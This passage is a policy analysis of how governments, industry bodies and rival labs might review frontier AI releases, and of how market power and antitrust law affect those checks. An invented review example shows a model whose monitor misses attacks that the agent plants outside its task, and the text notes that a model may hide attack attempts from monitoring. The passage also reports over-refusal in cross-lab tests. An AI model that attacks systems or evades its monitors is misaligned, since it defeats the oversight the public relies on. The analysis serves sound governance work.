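Khan suggests matching the centre's funding to its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. The extension would have to be short, because otherwise an understaffed centre could delay a release indefinitely by doing nothing. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, implies funding of about $100 million a year, roughly ten times the centre's reported budget. Even with that funding, Khan expects the centre to struggle to hire experts, because developers can pay them much more.

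The centre would also develop its tests with the companies it was testing. Khan accepts that the centre needs their expertise but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. Many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. If Congress overrode state laws before the centre had developed them, there could be a period when neither the federal government nor the states had working rules.

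The blueprint avoids giving one official control over every release, which Khan considers a legitimate aim. A published warning might also embarrass a developer and help victims sue it later, but neither embarrassment nor a lawsuit would undo a catastrophe. The developer would have to answer the centre's objections in public, but it would then decide for itself whether its answers justified the release.

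### An industry body or licensed verifiers

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed a body that would test models before release.

FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Its members pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. FINRA's staff inspect firms and can bring charges against them. An accused firm defends itself before a panel, usually of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. It can appeal first within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to the courts. These cases are contested, but they mostly concern something a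 firm has already done.

An AI body similar to FINRA could pay staff more than a government agency and update its tests faster, but it would probably have more trouble staying independent than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can survive angering one of them. An AI body might depend on half a dozen developers for nearly all its money, and its industry panellists would often have worked for the company under review or a rival.

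Having many members doesn't guarantee good inspections. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud. An AI body's power to block releases might need government backing. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, at least while a lawsuit continued.

Private organisations could instead do the testing under government supervision. Amodei's June essay suggests the government could authorise and inspect them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Anthropic already hosts evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that developers have not given evaluators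 the full employee-like access they promised, largely to protect trade secrets.

Developers might favour lenient verifiers, as factories in Gujarat did, unless the regulator assigned the verifiers. Khan questions whether private verifiers are necessary, because they are most useful when there are too many companies for officials to inspect. With about five frontier developers, government testers could be quicker to set up and more independent.

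Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. Embedded evaluators mostly inspect, but their work would become part of a contested review if they could file an objection that someone outside the company had to rule on before release.

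### Safety cases and agreed limits

The British offshore oil industry shows how a regulator can use a safety case. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators to have a safety case accepted by the regulator before they could operate. The regulator's specialists look for weaknesses in the case, and the operator must review it at least every five years. British guidance also puts the limit of tolerable risk at roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public.

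A government could likewise set a risk limit for AI, and developers would have to argue that the risk from their models fell below it. Suppose the limit is a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe per model per year. A developer estimates a 1% annual chance that its model will attempt a serious attack, a 1% chance that monitoring will miss it, and a 1% chance that a missed attack will become a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one in a million, a tenth of the limit.

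But a model that attempts an attack may also be able to hide it. If monitoring misses half of such attempts, the risk is 1 in 20,000, five times the limit. An opponent could make that argument without disputing any of the developer's test results.

Testing alone can't show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. Even if evaluators could safely try to trigger the failure, they would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in 100,000 runs. The government would also have to consider the combined risk from all models, which would be about 1 in 1,000 a year if 100 models each just met the limit.

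A developer can also write a safety case to satisfy the regulator rather than to find danger. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was already safe. Thezvi fears a similar problem with AI risk reports and notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and keeps another for its own decisions.

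Developers could also agree on limits among themselves, as OpenAI's Pachocki proposed in November 2026. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki didn't say what the initial limit should be or when it should begin.

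Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which is hard to compare between companies even if they use the same test data. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do, which makes their perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,300 on a logarithmic scale. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. If the other splits it into 1,700, its log-perplexity is 0.76, which looks much closer to a limit of 0.7. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would remove this difference.

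Pachocki also wants developers to work out together how they or others would attack one another's safety cases before anyone uses a model at the level where he expects new abilities. This could make the process contested if the attackers came from outside the company under review. But he leaves enforcement to developers, and UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders didn't explain in a follow-up statement what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Developers may also need legal permission to agree on limits, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei has suggested limited exemptions for safety work, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

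### Stress tests and approvals that expire

Each year, the US Federal Reserve publishes a scenario for a severe recession and estimates how much large banks would lose in it. Banks supply the data, but the Fed uses its own models. A bank with larger projected losses must generally keep more capital, so a poor result costs it money without shutting it down.

An AI regulator could give every developer's model the same simulated attacks, with the same tools and time. A poor score could trigger stronger monitoring or a smaller first group of customers. Applying one rule to everyone would leave less room for favouritism and let outsiders compare developers.

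Developers might train their models to pass the test, however. The Fed has the same problem with banks and long kept parts of its models secret, until banking groups sued in December 2024 to see more of them. An AI regulator could publish its methods and old tests while keeping the current ones secret. Even so, a test can cover only the dangers its designers think of. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after interest rates had risen sharply, while the Fed's main scenarios at the time assumed low or falling rates. (The bank had not yet had to take the test.)

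Bank stress tests are inspections rather than contested reviews. A bank can ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider its result, but no one in the process argues that a bank that passed should have failed.

Nuclear regulators in many countries also require a full re-examination of each plant about every ten years. The operator compares the plant with current safety standards, not just those in force when it was built, and proposes improvements. In France, the regulator sets conditions for the next ten years of operation. Canada holds public hearings on licence renewals and has a fund to help members of the public take part, which makes the process more contested.

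Approval of an AI model could last six months, then end unless the developer applied for renewal and the regulator was satisfied. A missed deadline would therefore stop the model's use, the opposite of what OpenAI proposes. The regulator would consider new attack methods and better safeguards even if the model hadn't changed.

By the time a model's approval is due for renewal, hospitals and other customers might depend on the model, and a regulator would be reluctant to switch it off, so renewals could become routine. The regulator could make a refusal easier to carry out by removing the most dangerous permissions first, such as the ability to act without a person's approval. None of this would work for a model with published weights.

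### A hearing with a paid opponent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for advice on a new drug. The manufacturer and FDA reviewers normally present separate analyses, members of the public can speak, and the committee votes. The FDA then makes the final decision.

FDA reviewers come closest to being a drug's opponents, but arguing against it isn't their job. In November 2020, the FDA and Biogen produced a joint briefing document on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although an FDA statistician disagreed with its favourable view. None of the 11 committee members voted that the main trial was enough to show that the drug worked. The hearing exposed the weakness of the evidence, but the FDA approved the drug the following June on different grounds, and three committee members resigned.

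A hearing on whether to release an AI model could include a permanent opponent. The regulator would appoint a team to this role and pay it a fixed amount from a levy on all frontier developers. The team would get the same access as embedded evaluators. Before each release, it would have to file its strongest objections or state that it had found none. A separate panel would rule on the objections.

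A team whose job is to object might exaggerate small problems. The panel could publish how often it accepts each team's objections, and the regulator could stop appointing teams that repeatedly exaggerate. Paying only for successful objections would be a mistake, because teams would then avoid difficult cases. The panel should also hear how a delay would harm people who need the model, since the objecting team would have little reason to mention it.

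Some evidence, such as instructions for an attack, would have to stay secret. The panel could hear that evidence in private and publish the rest. The panel would need to decide what counted as secret, because a developer with that power could hide embarrassing findings.

### Tests by rivals

A rival developer could also act as the opponent. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed, then published the results in August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

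The exercise showed that rivals could find and publish unflattering results. But it was not a contested review of a release decision, because the models were already on sale and nobody had to rule on the findings.

In September 2026, Elon Musk called on leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. A regulator could turn this testing into a contested review by requiring the rival to file objections, which the regulator would then rule on. Rivals shouldn't have a veto, since they could profit from any delay.

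Two companies that test each other might also tacitly agree to go easy on each other. With five developers, a regulator could arrange the tests in a circle, so that no company tested the one testing it. The regulator would also have to stop the companies from using the process to coordinate their launches. Khan warns that OpenAI's request for legal certainty when developers collaborate on safety carries this danger, because the precedents mostly cover narrow facts about cyber threats rather than matters related to product releases.

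### One model through a 90-day review

An example with an invented company and figures shows how a hearing with a paid opponent might work. Halden finishes training a model called Kestrel in February 2027 and wants to sell it both as a chatbot and as an agent that operates other software. The law limits the review to Amodei's four dangers and requires a developer's monitoring to catch at least 95% of an agent's attempts to attack systems outside its task.

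During the review, Halden can run Kestrel only in closed environments and can't use it to build a successor. The review therefore takes place during the 90-day wait Amodei proposes and doesn't add to it.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Halden files a frozen copy of Kestrel, its safety case, its full test records and its release plan |
| 3 March | The agency appoints a panel of three and picks an opponent by lottery from teams it has already vetted |
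| 8 March to 9 April | The opponent's six specialists work inside Halden |
| 12 April | The opponent files three objections |
| 26 April | Halden replies |
| 3 to 7 May | The agency's own testers repeat the disputed tests |
| 12 and 13 May | The panel holds a hearing, partly in private |
| 28 May | The panel rules |

The opponent first objects that Halden's biology tests used only a version of Kestrel that refuses harmful requests. Before replying, Halden tests a version that does not refuse them. That version scores below the danger level, so the opponent withdraws the objection. The opponent also objects that Kestrel can write convincing scam emails, but the panel refuses to consider this because fraud is not one of the four dangers. This limit protects Halden from an open-ended veto, though it leaves a real harm for other laws to address.

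The remaining dispute is about monitoring. Halden reports in its safety case that its monitor caught 392 of 400 planted attacks, or 98%. The opponent argues that Halden had trained the monitor on similar attacks, so it wrote 120 new ones. The monitor caught 96 of them, or 80%, and the agency's testers got the same result. Halden replies that 20 of the 24 missed attacks relied on details of the monitor that a real agent wouldn't know. Excluding those 20, the monitor caught 96 of 100 and passed.

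The result now depends on how many of the 20 attacks used details that Kestrel could have learned. According to Halden's access records, its agents could open internal documents containing the details used in 14 of them, so the panel counts those 14 and excludes the other six. The monitor therefore fails, having caught 96 of 114 attacks, or 84%.

The panel votes two to one to let Halden sell the chatbot from 1 June but to restrict the agent to 50 vetted customers on closed networks. Everyone else must wait for the agent until the monitor detects at least 95% of a fresh set of attacks. The dissenting member would also have given hospitals access to the agent, because they need it to find security flaws. Halden can appeal to a court, but the restriction stays in force during the appeal. The approval expires after six months.

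Halden moves the documents out of its agents' reach and retrains the monitor. On 25 June, the monitor catches 116 of 120 new attacks (97%), and Halden releases the agent to everyone on 1 July. If Halden had planned to release both products on 1 May, the review would have delayed the chatbot by one month and the agent by two.

If the agency held 30 such reviews a year, with six specialists working on each for three months, it would need about 50 full-time specialists for the opposing teams alone. At $3 million per review, the total would be $90 million a year, nearly all the funding the draft House bill implies for the federal testing centre. Finding the specialists would probably be harder than raising the money, because many of the best candidates already work for the developers.

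## How entrenched market power weakens these checks

A powerful developer can weaken outside checks by employing many of the specialists who could review its models, keeping its customers after a failure, or influencing the people who write the rules it must follow. Entrenched market power is a lasting ability to keep customers and profit margins despite failures, because it is hard for customers to leave or for competitors to enter the market. A developer can have the best model or the most customers without being entrenched.

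### A changing lead and concentrated suppliers

The best model rarely stays the best for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since it lost first place in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

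These figures count models rather than companies, so they overstate how vulnerable the companies are. The first five models in Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models are OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. In two of the four changes from one model to the next, OpenAI replaced its own model.

The leading developers' competitors are close behind, however. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A customer unhappy with the leading developer can therefore find a model nearly as good, often at a lower price. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open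 Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats".

The supply of computing power is much more concentrated. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models. Once all the capacity is available, those payments will total about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

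Anthropic had raised about $141 billion before its stock market listing, by thezvi's count, and the listing in November brought in another $81.3 billion. Few newcomers could raise enough money to compete on that scale. Large technology companies also own parts of the developers they supply. Microsoft, for example, holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Competition authorities have worried about these ties. Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024) reported that the head of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had described an "interconnected web" of AI partnerships. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the money they received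 on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned that these arrangements could make it harder for a developer to change cloud supplier and could give the investors sensitive information about the developer.

Britain's competition authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had roughly 30% to 40% of the country's cloud infrastructure market, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched providers each year. More recently, authorities in the US, the EU and Britain have been investigating AI bundling, where a company adds AI to a product its customers already depend on, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

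Customers may find it easier to leave a developer than a cloud company. Amazon's cloud service offers models from several developers, so a business can replace Claude with a competing model and remain an Amazon customer. This makes developers' market position less secure and gives Amazon more influence over them.

### Customers who cannot easily leave

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Leaving may still be expensive, because a customer may have to retest its software, retrain staff and repeat security checks. AI agents can make switching more expensive because they have access to a company's files and are part of its everyday procedures.

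Suppose errors from a careless developer's model cost a business $20,000 a month, and switching to another developer would cost $300,000. The business expects to choose a model again in a year anyway. Staying until then would cost $240,000, so it stays, though it would leave if switching cost $150,000.

Customers vary widely in how prepared they are to lose access to an AI model. In the summer of 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and Anthropic could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. Jan Karstens, a software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, says teams that had planned for such a loss barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble. In a survey of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop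 functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Zapier sells tools that connect to many AI models, so it has an interest in publicising this problem.

Shapiro's condition for careful supply assumed that every customer leaves after a failure. Suppose instead that only a share q leaves. As before, p is the price, c_H and c_L are the costs of careful and careless supply, and r is the interest rate per period. A seller that is careless once saves c_H − c_L. It then loses the margin p − c_H in every later period on each customer who left, and that loss is worth q(p − c_H)/r today. Care pays at least as well as carelessness when

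q(p − c_H)/r ≥ c_H − c_L.

The same condition applies to a seller that is careless in every period and loses the same share of its remaining customers each time. With the same costs as before (60 for careful supply, 50 for careless) and 10% interest, two sellers compare as follows:

| | Contested seller | Entrenched seller |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 65 | 80 |
| Share of customers who leave after a failure | 60% | 3% |
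| Value of the future profit lost | 30 | 6 |
| Saving from carelessness | 10 | 10 |
| Does care pay? | Yes | No |
| Smallest share leaving that would make care pay | 20% | 5% |

The entrenched seller's margin is four times as large, so it loses more on each customer who leaves. Losing only 5% of its customers would therefore be enough to keep it careful. But carelessness drives away fewer customers than that, so it is still more profitable than care.

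Market power makes a seller more careful if it raises the margin by a larger factor than it reduces the share of customers who leave after a failure. If 30% of the entrenched seller's customers left, it would lose 60 in profit, twice as much as the contested seller. The formula leaves out potential customers who hear about the failure and never sign up. In a fast-growing market, losing them could be a larger penalty than losing existing customers.

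Von Thun suggests using competition law and interoperability rules, which require products to work with competitors' products, to prevent AI companies from locking customers in. A September 2026 court ruling on Google's advertising business is a partial precedent. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the judge refused to break up the business but ordered Google to let website publishers export their data, which makes switching easier. Similar rules for AI could give customers more influence without requiring a regulator to judge how safe a model is, but they would do little about harm to people who aren't customers.

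### When a secure leader can wait

A secure market position may also make a developer more cautious. If its customers will wait for its next model, it loses less revenue by delaying a release as a precaution. It also has more future profit to lose in a disaster that ends its business.

Banking provides the best-known evidence for this argument. Because the government insures most deposits, depositors have little reason to demand higher interest from a risky bank, which may tempt its owners to take more risk. But the owners also lose the bank's charter, or licence, if it fails. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) argued that American banks took more risk as growing competition made their charters less valuable. Large banks with more market power, which Keeley inferred from their stock market value, held more capital. They also paid lower interest on large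 uninsured deposits, a sign that those depositors considered them safer.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) challenged this argument by pointing out that a bank with market power charges borrowers higher interest, which can push them into riskier projects and make them more likely to default. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) replied that competition also reduces what a bank earns from loans that are repaid, leaving it less money to cover losses on the others. In their model, adding banks to a concentrated market can make bank failures less likely at first, then more likely as the number of banks keeps growing.

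The data are mixed too. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that loan losses fell after American states let banks open branches more freely, while Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) found that stronger competition increased banks' risk.

An invented example shows how the argument might apply to AI. Suppose that releasing a model a month early adds a 0.1% chance of an accident that would end the developer's business. A developer with a secure market position and a value of $1 trillion would gain $300 million from the early release, less than its expected loss of $1 billion, so it waits. A less secure developer worth $200 billion has an expected loss of $200 million but might gain $2 billion by taking the lead, so it releases early.

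The secure developer's caution depends on the accident ending its business. If the government would probably rescue the developer because hospitals and the armed forces relied on it, the added chance of losing the business might be only 0.02%. Its expected loss would then be $200 million, which is less than the gain from releasing early.

The model by Fudenberg and Koh suggests another limit to this argument, because a leader with loyal customers loses less by pausing. In the earlier example based on the model, each month of a rival's full-speed progress lowers a firm's profits by about 6%, so a leader that paused for three months while its rival went at full speed would lose about 16% of its profits. If customers were loyal enough to reduce the monthly loss to 1%, the same pause would lower the leader's profits by only 3%.

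But two equally advanced firms with such loyal customers would be less willing to pace together. They would get the same benefit as before from their own progress and lose less from each other's, so racing would be more profitable for both. The danger needed to make pacing worthwhile would rise from 2% a month to 4.5%. (The model would also require them to discount future profits by more than 9% a month, which is very impatient.)

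A secure market position is therefore most likely to make a developer careful about catastrophes that would destroy the company, if its rivals are far behind and it doesn't expect to be rescued. It is likely to make the developer less careful about failures that customers will tolerate, and it gives the developer little reason to prevent harm to outsiders when that harm wouldn't threaten its business.

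No leading developer seems to be that secure now. Anthropic's six-week training delay was almost as long as the median model's time at the top of Epoch AI's index. On thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (using AI to build ever better AI). The European Union's top antitrust official says competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

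Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, applies the argument for security to the country as a whole. InfoCom reports that he told lawmakers tighter controls on technology exports to China would preserve the American lead and let companies develop models more carefully. An average lead of seven months is long enough to cover the 60 to 90-day wait he proposes before a model helps build its successors. But an American developer that waited would still risk falling behind domestic competitors unless they waited too.

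### Influence over reviewers and officials

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or reviewer comes to serve the firms it oversees. This can happen without bribery if a reviewer depends on a developer for access, information or a future job.

Control over access affects critics beyond the official evaluators. According to aicentral, members of Project Glasswing, a group Anthropic created to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, get exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model. This lets them repair systems before attackers have a similar tool. But it may also make some of the security experts best able to criticise the model hesitant to upset the company that supplies it.

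People also move between developers and the organisations that study or regulate them. Besides the two contributors to the study by Singer and colleagues who left for Anthropic and California's reporting office, one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. These people understand how developers work, which is hard to learn from outside. But a reviewer who hopes to join a developer may avoid embarrassing it. A waiting period like the one in an earlier version of California's AB 1405 would reduce this risk but would also make recruitment harder.

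Developers and their leaders also spend money on politics, but not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes separate state rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million, twice the annual budget of the federal testing centre, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

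Governments need developers for campaign donations, but regulators also draw on their technical expertise, and national security officials want the best models. According to InfoCom, President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Von Thun argues that large technology companies can invoke national security to support policies that also suit their commercial interests.

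A government has more leverage when it can choose among several suppliers, as the Pentagon could in its dispute with Anthropic. If only one company could supply a system the military depended on, officials would be much less willing to suspend it. But the Pentagon used its leverage to oppose restrictions on AI, so government leverage doesn't necessarily make developers more careful.

Regulators depend on developers for the evidence they need to act, which may be a more immediate problem than developers controlling their regulators. The record so far does not suggest that developers have such control. California has sued OpenAI, the FTC is investigating several developers, and the federal government forced Anthropic to restrict its top models.

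### Rules that could keep rivals out

Some critics think large developers ask for regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors. In September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about Silicon Valley's established companies.

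The timing of developers' calls for a slower pace has also raised suspicions. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the calls came just as Chinese models with published weights were undercutting the developers' prices. She thinks the developers are worried about both safety and their business.

A rule can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. If every developer had to pay for a $3 million review, the cost would be less than 0.01% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in annual sales. For a start-up with $20 million in sales, it would be 15%.

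Delays can have a similar effect. If a review took established developers 12 weeks and a newcomer 19 because it had never done one before, the extra seven weeks would equal the median model's time at the top of Epoch AI's index. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, warned that a new agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval and American companies would fall behind Chinese ones, according to Fortune (2026).

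In a reply to another critic on X, Amodei called it a false choice that AI must either be widely distributed or be concentrated in a few hands through regulation. He noted that many people see regulation as a way to constrain corporate power. Others besides the companies have also asked for a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh cite an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

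Lawmakers can also limit the main duties to large developers, as California, New York and Illinois do with their $500 million revenue threshold. A $3 million review would cost a company at that threshold 0.6% of its revenue. A flat fee would still take a larger share of revenue from a company just above the threshold than from OpenAI, but a regulator could charge fees in proportion to revenue.

Exempting small developers is also risky. If models with published weights are only four months behind the frontier, a company with little revenue could soon release a model as dangerous as today's frontier models. To protect the public without making it much more expensive for newcomers to enter the market, lawmakers could require every developer of such a model to pass the same safety tests, with public money paying for small developers' tests.

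Some rules would exclude competitors whatever their size. For example, a developer that has published a model's weights can't meet a requirement to be able to recall the model. There is good reason to worry about published weights, because users can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. But banning their release would also eliminate some of the strongest price competition that closed developers face.

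Several of Amodei's proposals would directly help Anthropic against Chinese competitors. He wants to block shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop people there from using data centres remotely. He also wants stricter measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Other parts of his plan would burden Anthropic. According to InfoCom, states could set stricter rules than the federal government, and companies could be liable for harm even if they had followed every safety rule.

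Amodei's motives are hard to judge from his proposals alone. It is more useful to ask what each rule would prevent, whether a capable newcomer could comply, and whether another rule could provide the same protection with less harm to competition.

### When rivals may slow down together

A developer can lawfully decide on its own to slow down, but agreeing with its rivals to do so may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against unreasonable restraints of trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing or a bare agreement to restrict output, are illegal per se, which means that the companies can't defend them by showing benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

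The main uncertainty is whether a court would see a slowdown as a bare restriction on output. According to the law firm, a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each developer setting its own schedule, much more favourably than an agreement to slow capability development. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge similarly argued that the developers should have emphasised shared safety procedures, with slower releases merely a consequence.

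A safety motive may not justify an agreement to limit competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering work, but the court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

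David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic about agreements on AI. He argues that the law protects such agreements if their restrictions are part of a legitimate collaboration, because preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run.

Antitrust law can also protect competition on safety. European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, Clubic reports. AI developers might face similar antitrust action if they agreed on a safety standard and promised not to exceed it.

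| What developers do | Likely treatment under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One developer delays a model on its own | Lawful |
| Developers share technical warnings about attacks and security flaws | Usually lawful |
| They fund safety research or test models together but choose their own release dates | Rule of reason; often lawful |
| They agree on safeguards that a model must have before release | Uncertain; depends on how much the agreement restricts competition |
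| They agree to release models later or use less computing power, without any wider collaboration | Possibly illegal per se |
| Congress requires all of them to wait | Lawful, because the delay doesn't depend on a private agreement |

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. They rely partly on a statement that senior employees of several developers signed in July, and on the other companies' public support for Amodei's September essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They will have to show that the four companies made an agreement, not just that each publicly supported the same idea.

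Successful plaintiffs in US antitrust cases can generally recover three times their losses. If a court found that an illegal agreement to slow releases had cost 20 million subscribers $3 a month each for six months, the developers would owe more than $1 billion, three times the $360 million loss. In principle, agreeing to release models more cautiously could cost developers far more than California's $1 million fine for breaking a safety framework.

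CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, said developers didn't need to wait for an exemption, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The companies may have different activities in mind, since sharing test results carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a pace.

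The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but saw some value in guidance from regulators. One noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the request for an exemption a ruse.

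Similarly, regulators said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate their pace or release dates. Regulators also withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have not replaced them, though they asked for public comments on a replacement in early 2026, according to aicentral.

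In the meantime, developers can ask the Justice Department to state, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Customers could still sue despite guidance or a review letter, though a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

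Congress could offer more protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it doesn't clearly cover an agreement to slow down. Lawfare has published a proposal for new legal protections for safety cooperation. Some details would be difficult. For example, aicentral reports that one research group wants a 25% market-share threshold for joint research. If the threshold applied to the partners' combined share, it could exclude the leading developers, whose cooperation matters most.

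An antitrust exemption could cover only specified activities, with a government official present and a published record of what the companies agreed. It could expire after a year or two and require any standard to be open to smaller developers. These conditions would make it harder for the companies to discuss prices or exclude rivals, but they wouldn't ensure that the agreed pace was safe.

If Congress required the delay, developers would not need an agreement. They can generally lobby together for such a law without violating antitrust rules, even if it would hurt their competitors.

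## What preceded delayed, restricted and hurried releases

Congress has not required any delay, so most decisions to wait or hurry have been the developers' own. The events just before a decision give some idea of what caused it. The best-documented cases run from April 2025 to November 2026, and nearly all involve OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models, down from months previously. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that competitive pressure was the cause. One of them, who had six months to test GPT-4, said some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing. Some testers were given less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more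 efficient. That may be partly true, but automated tests mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of.

The day before o3's launch, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*. It allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Another developer's careless release could therefore lead OpenAI to loosen its own rules, though the public announcement would let outsiders object. OpenAI has apparently never announced such an adjustment.

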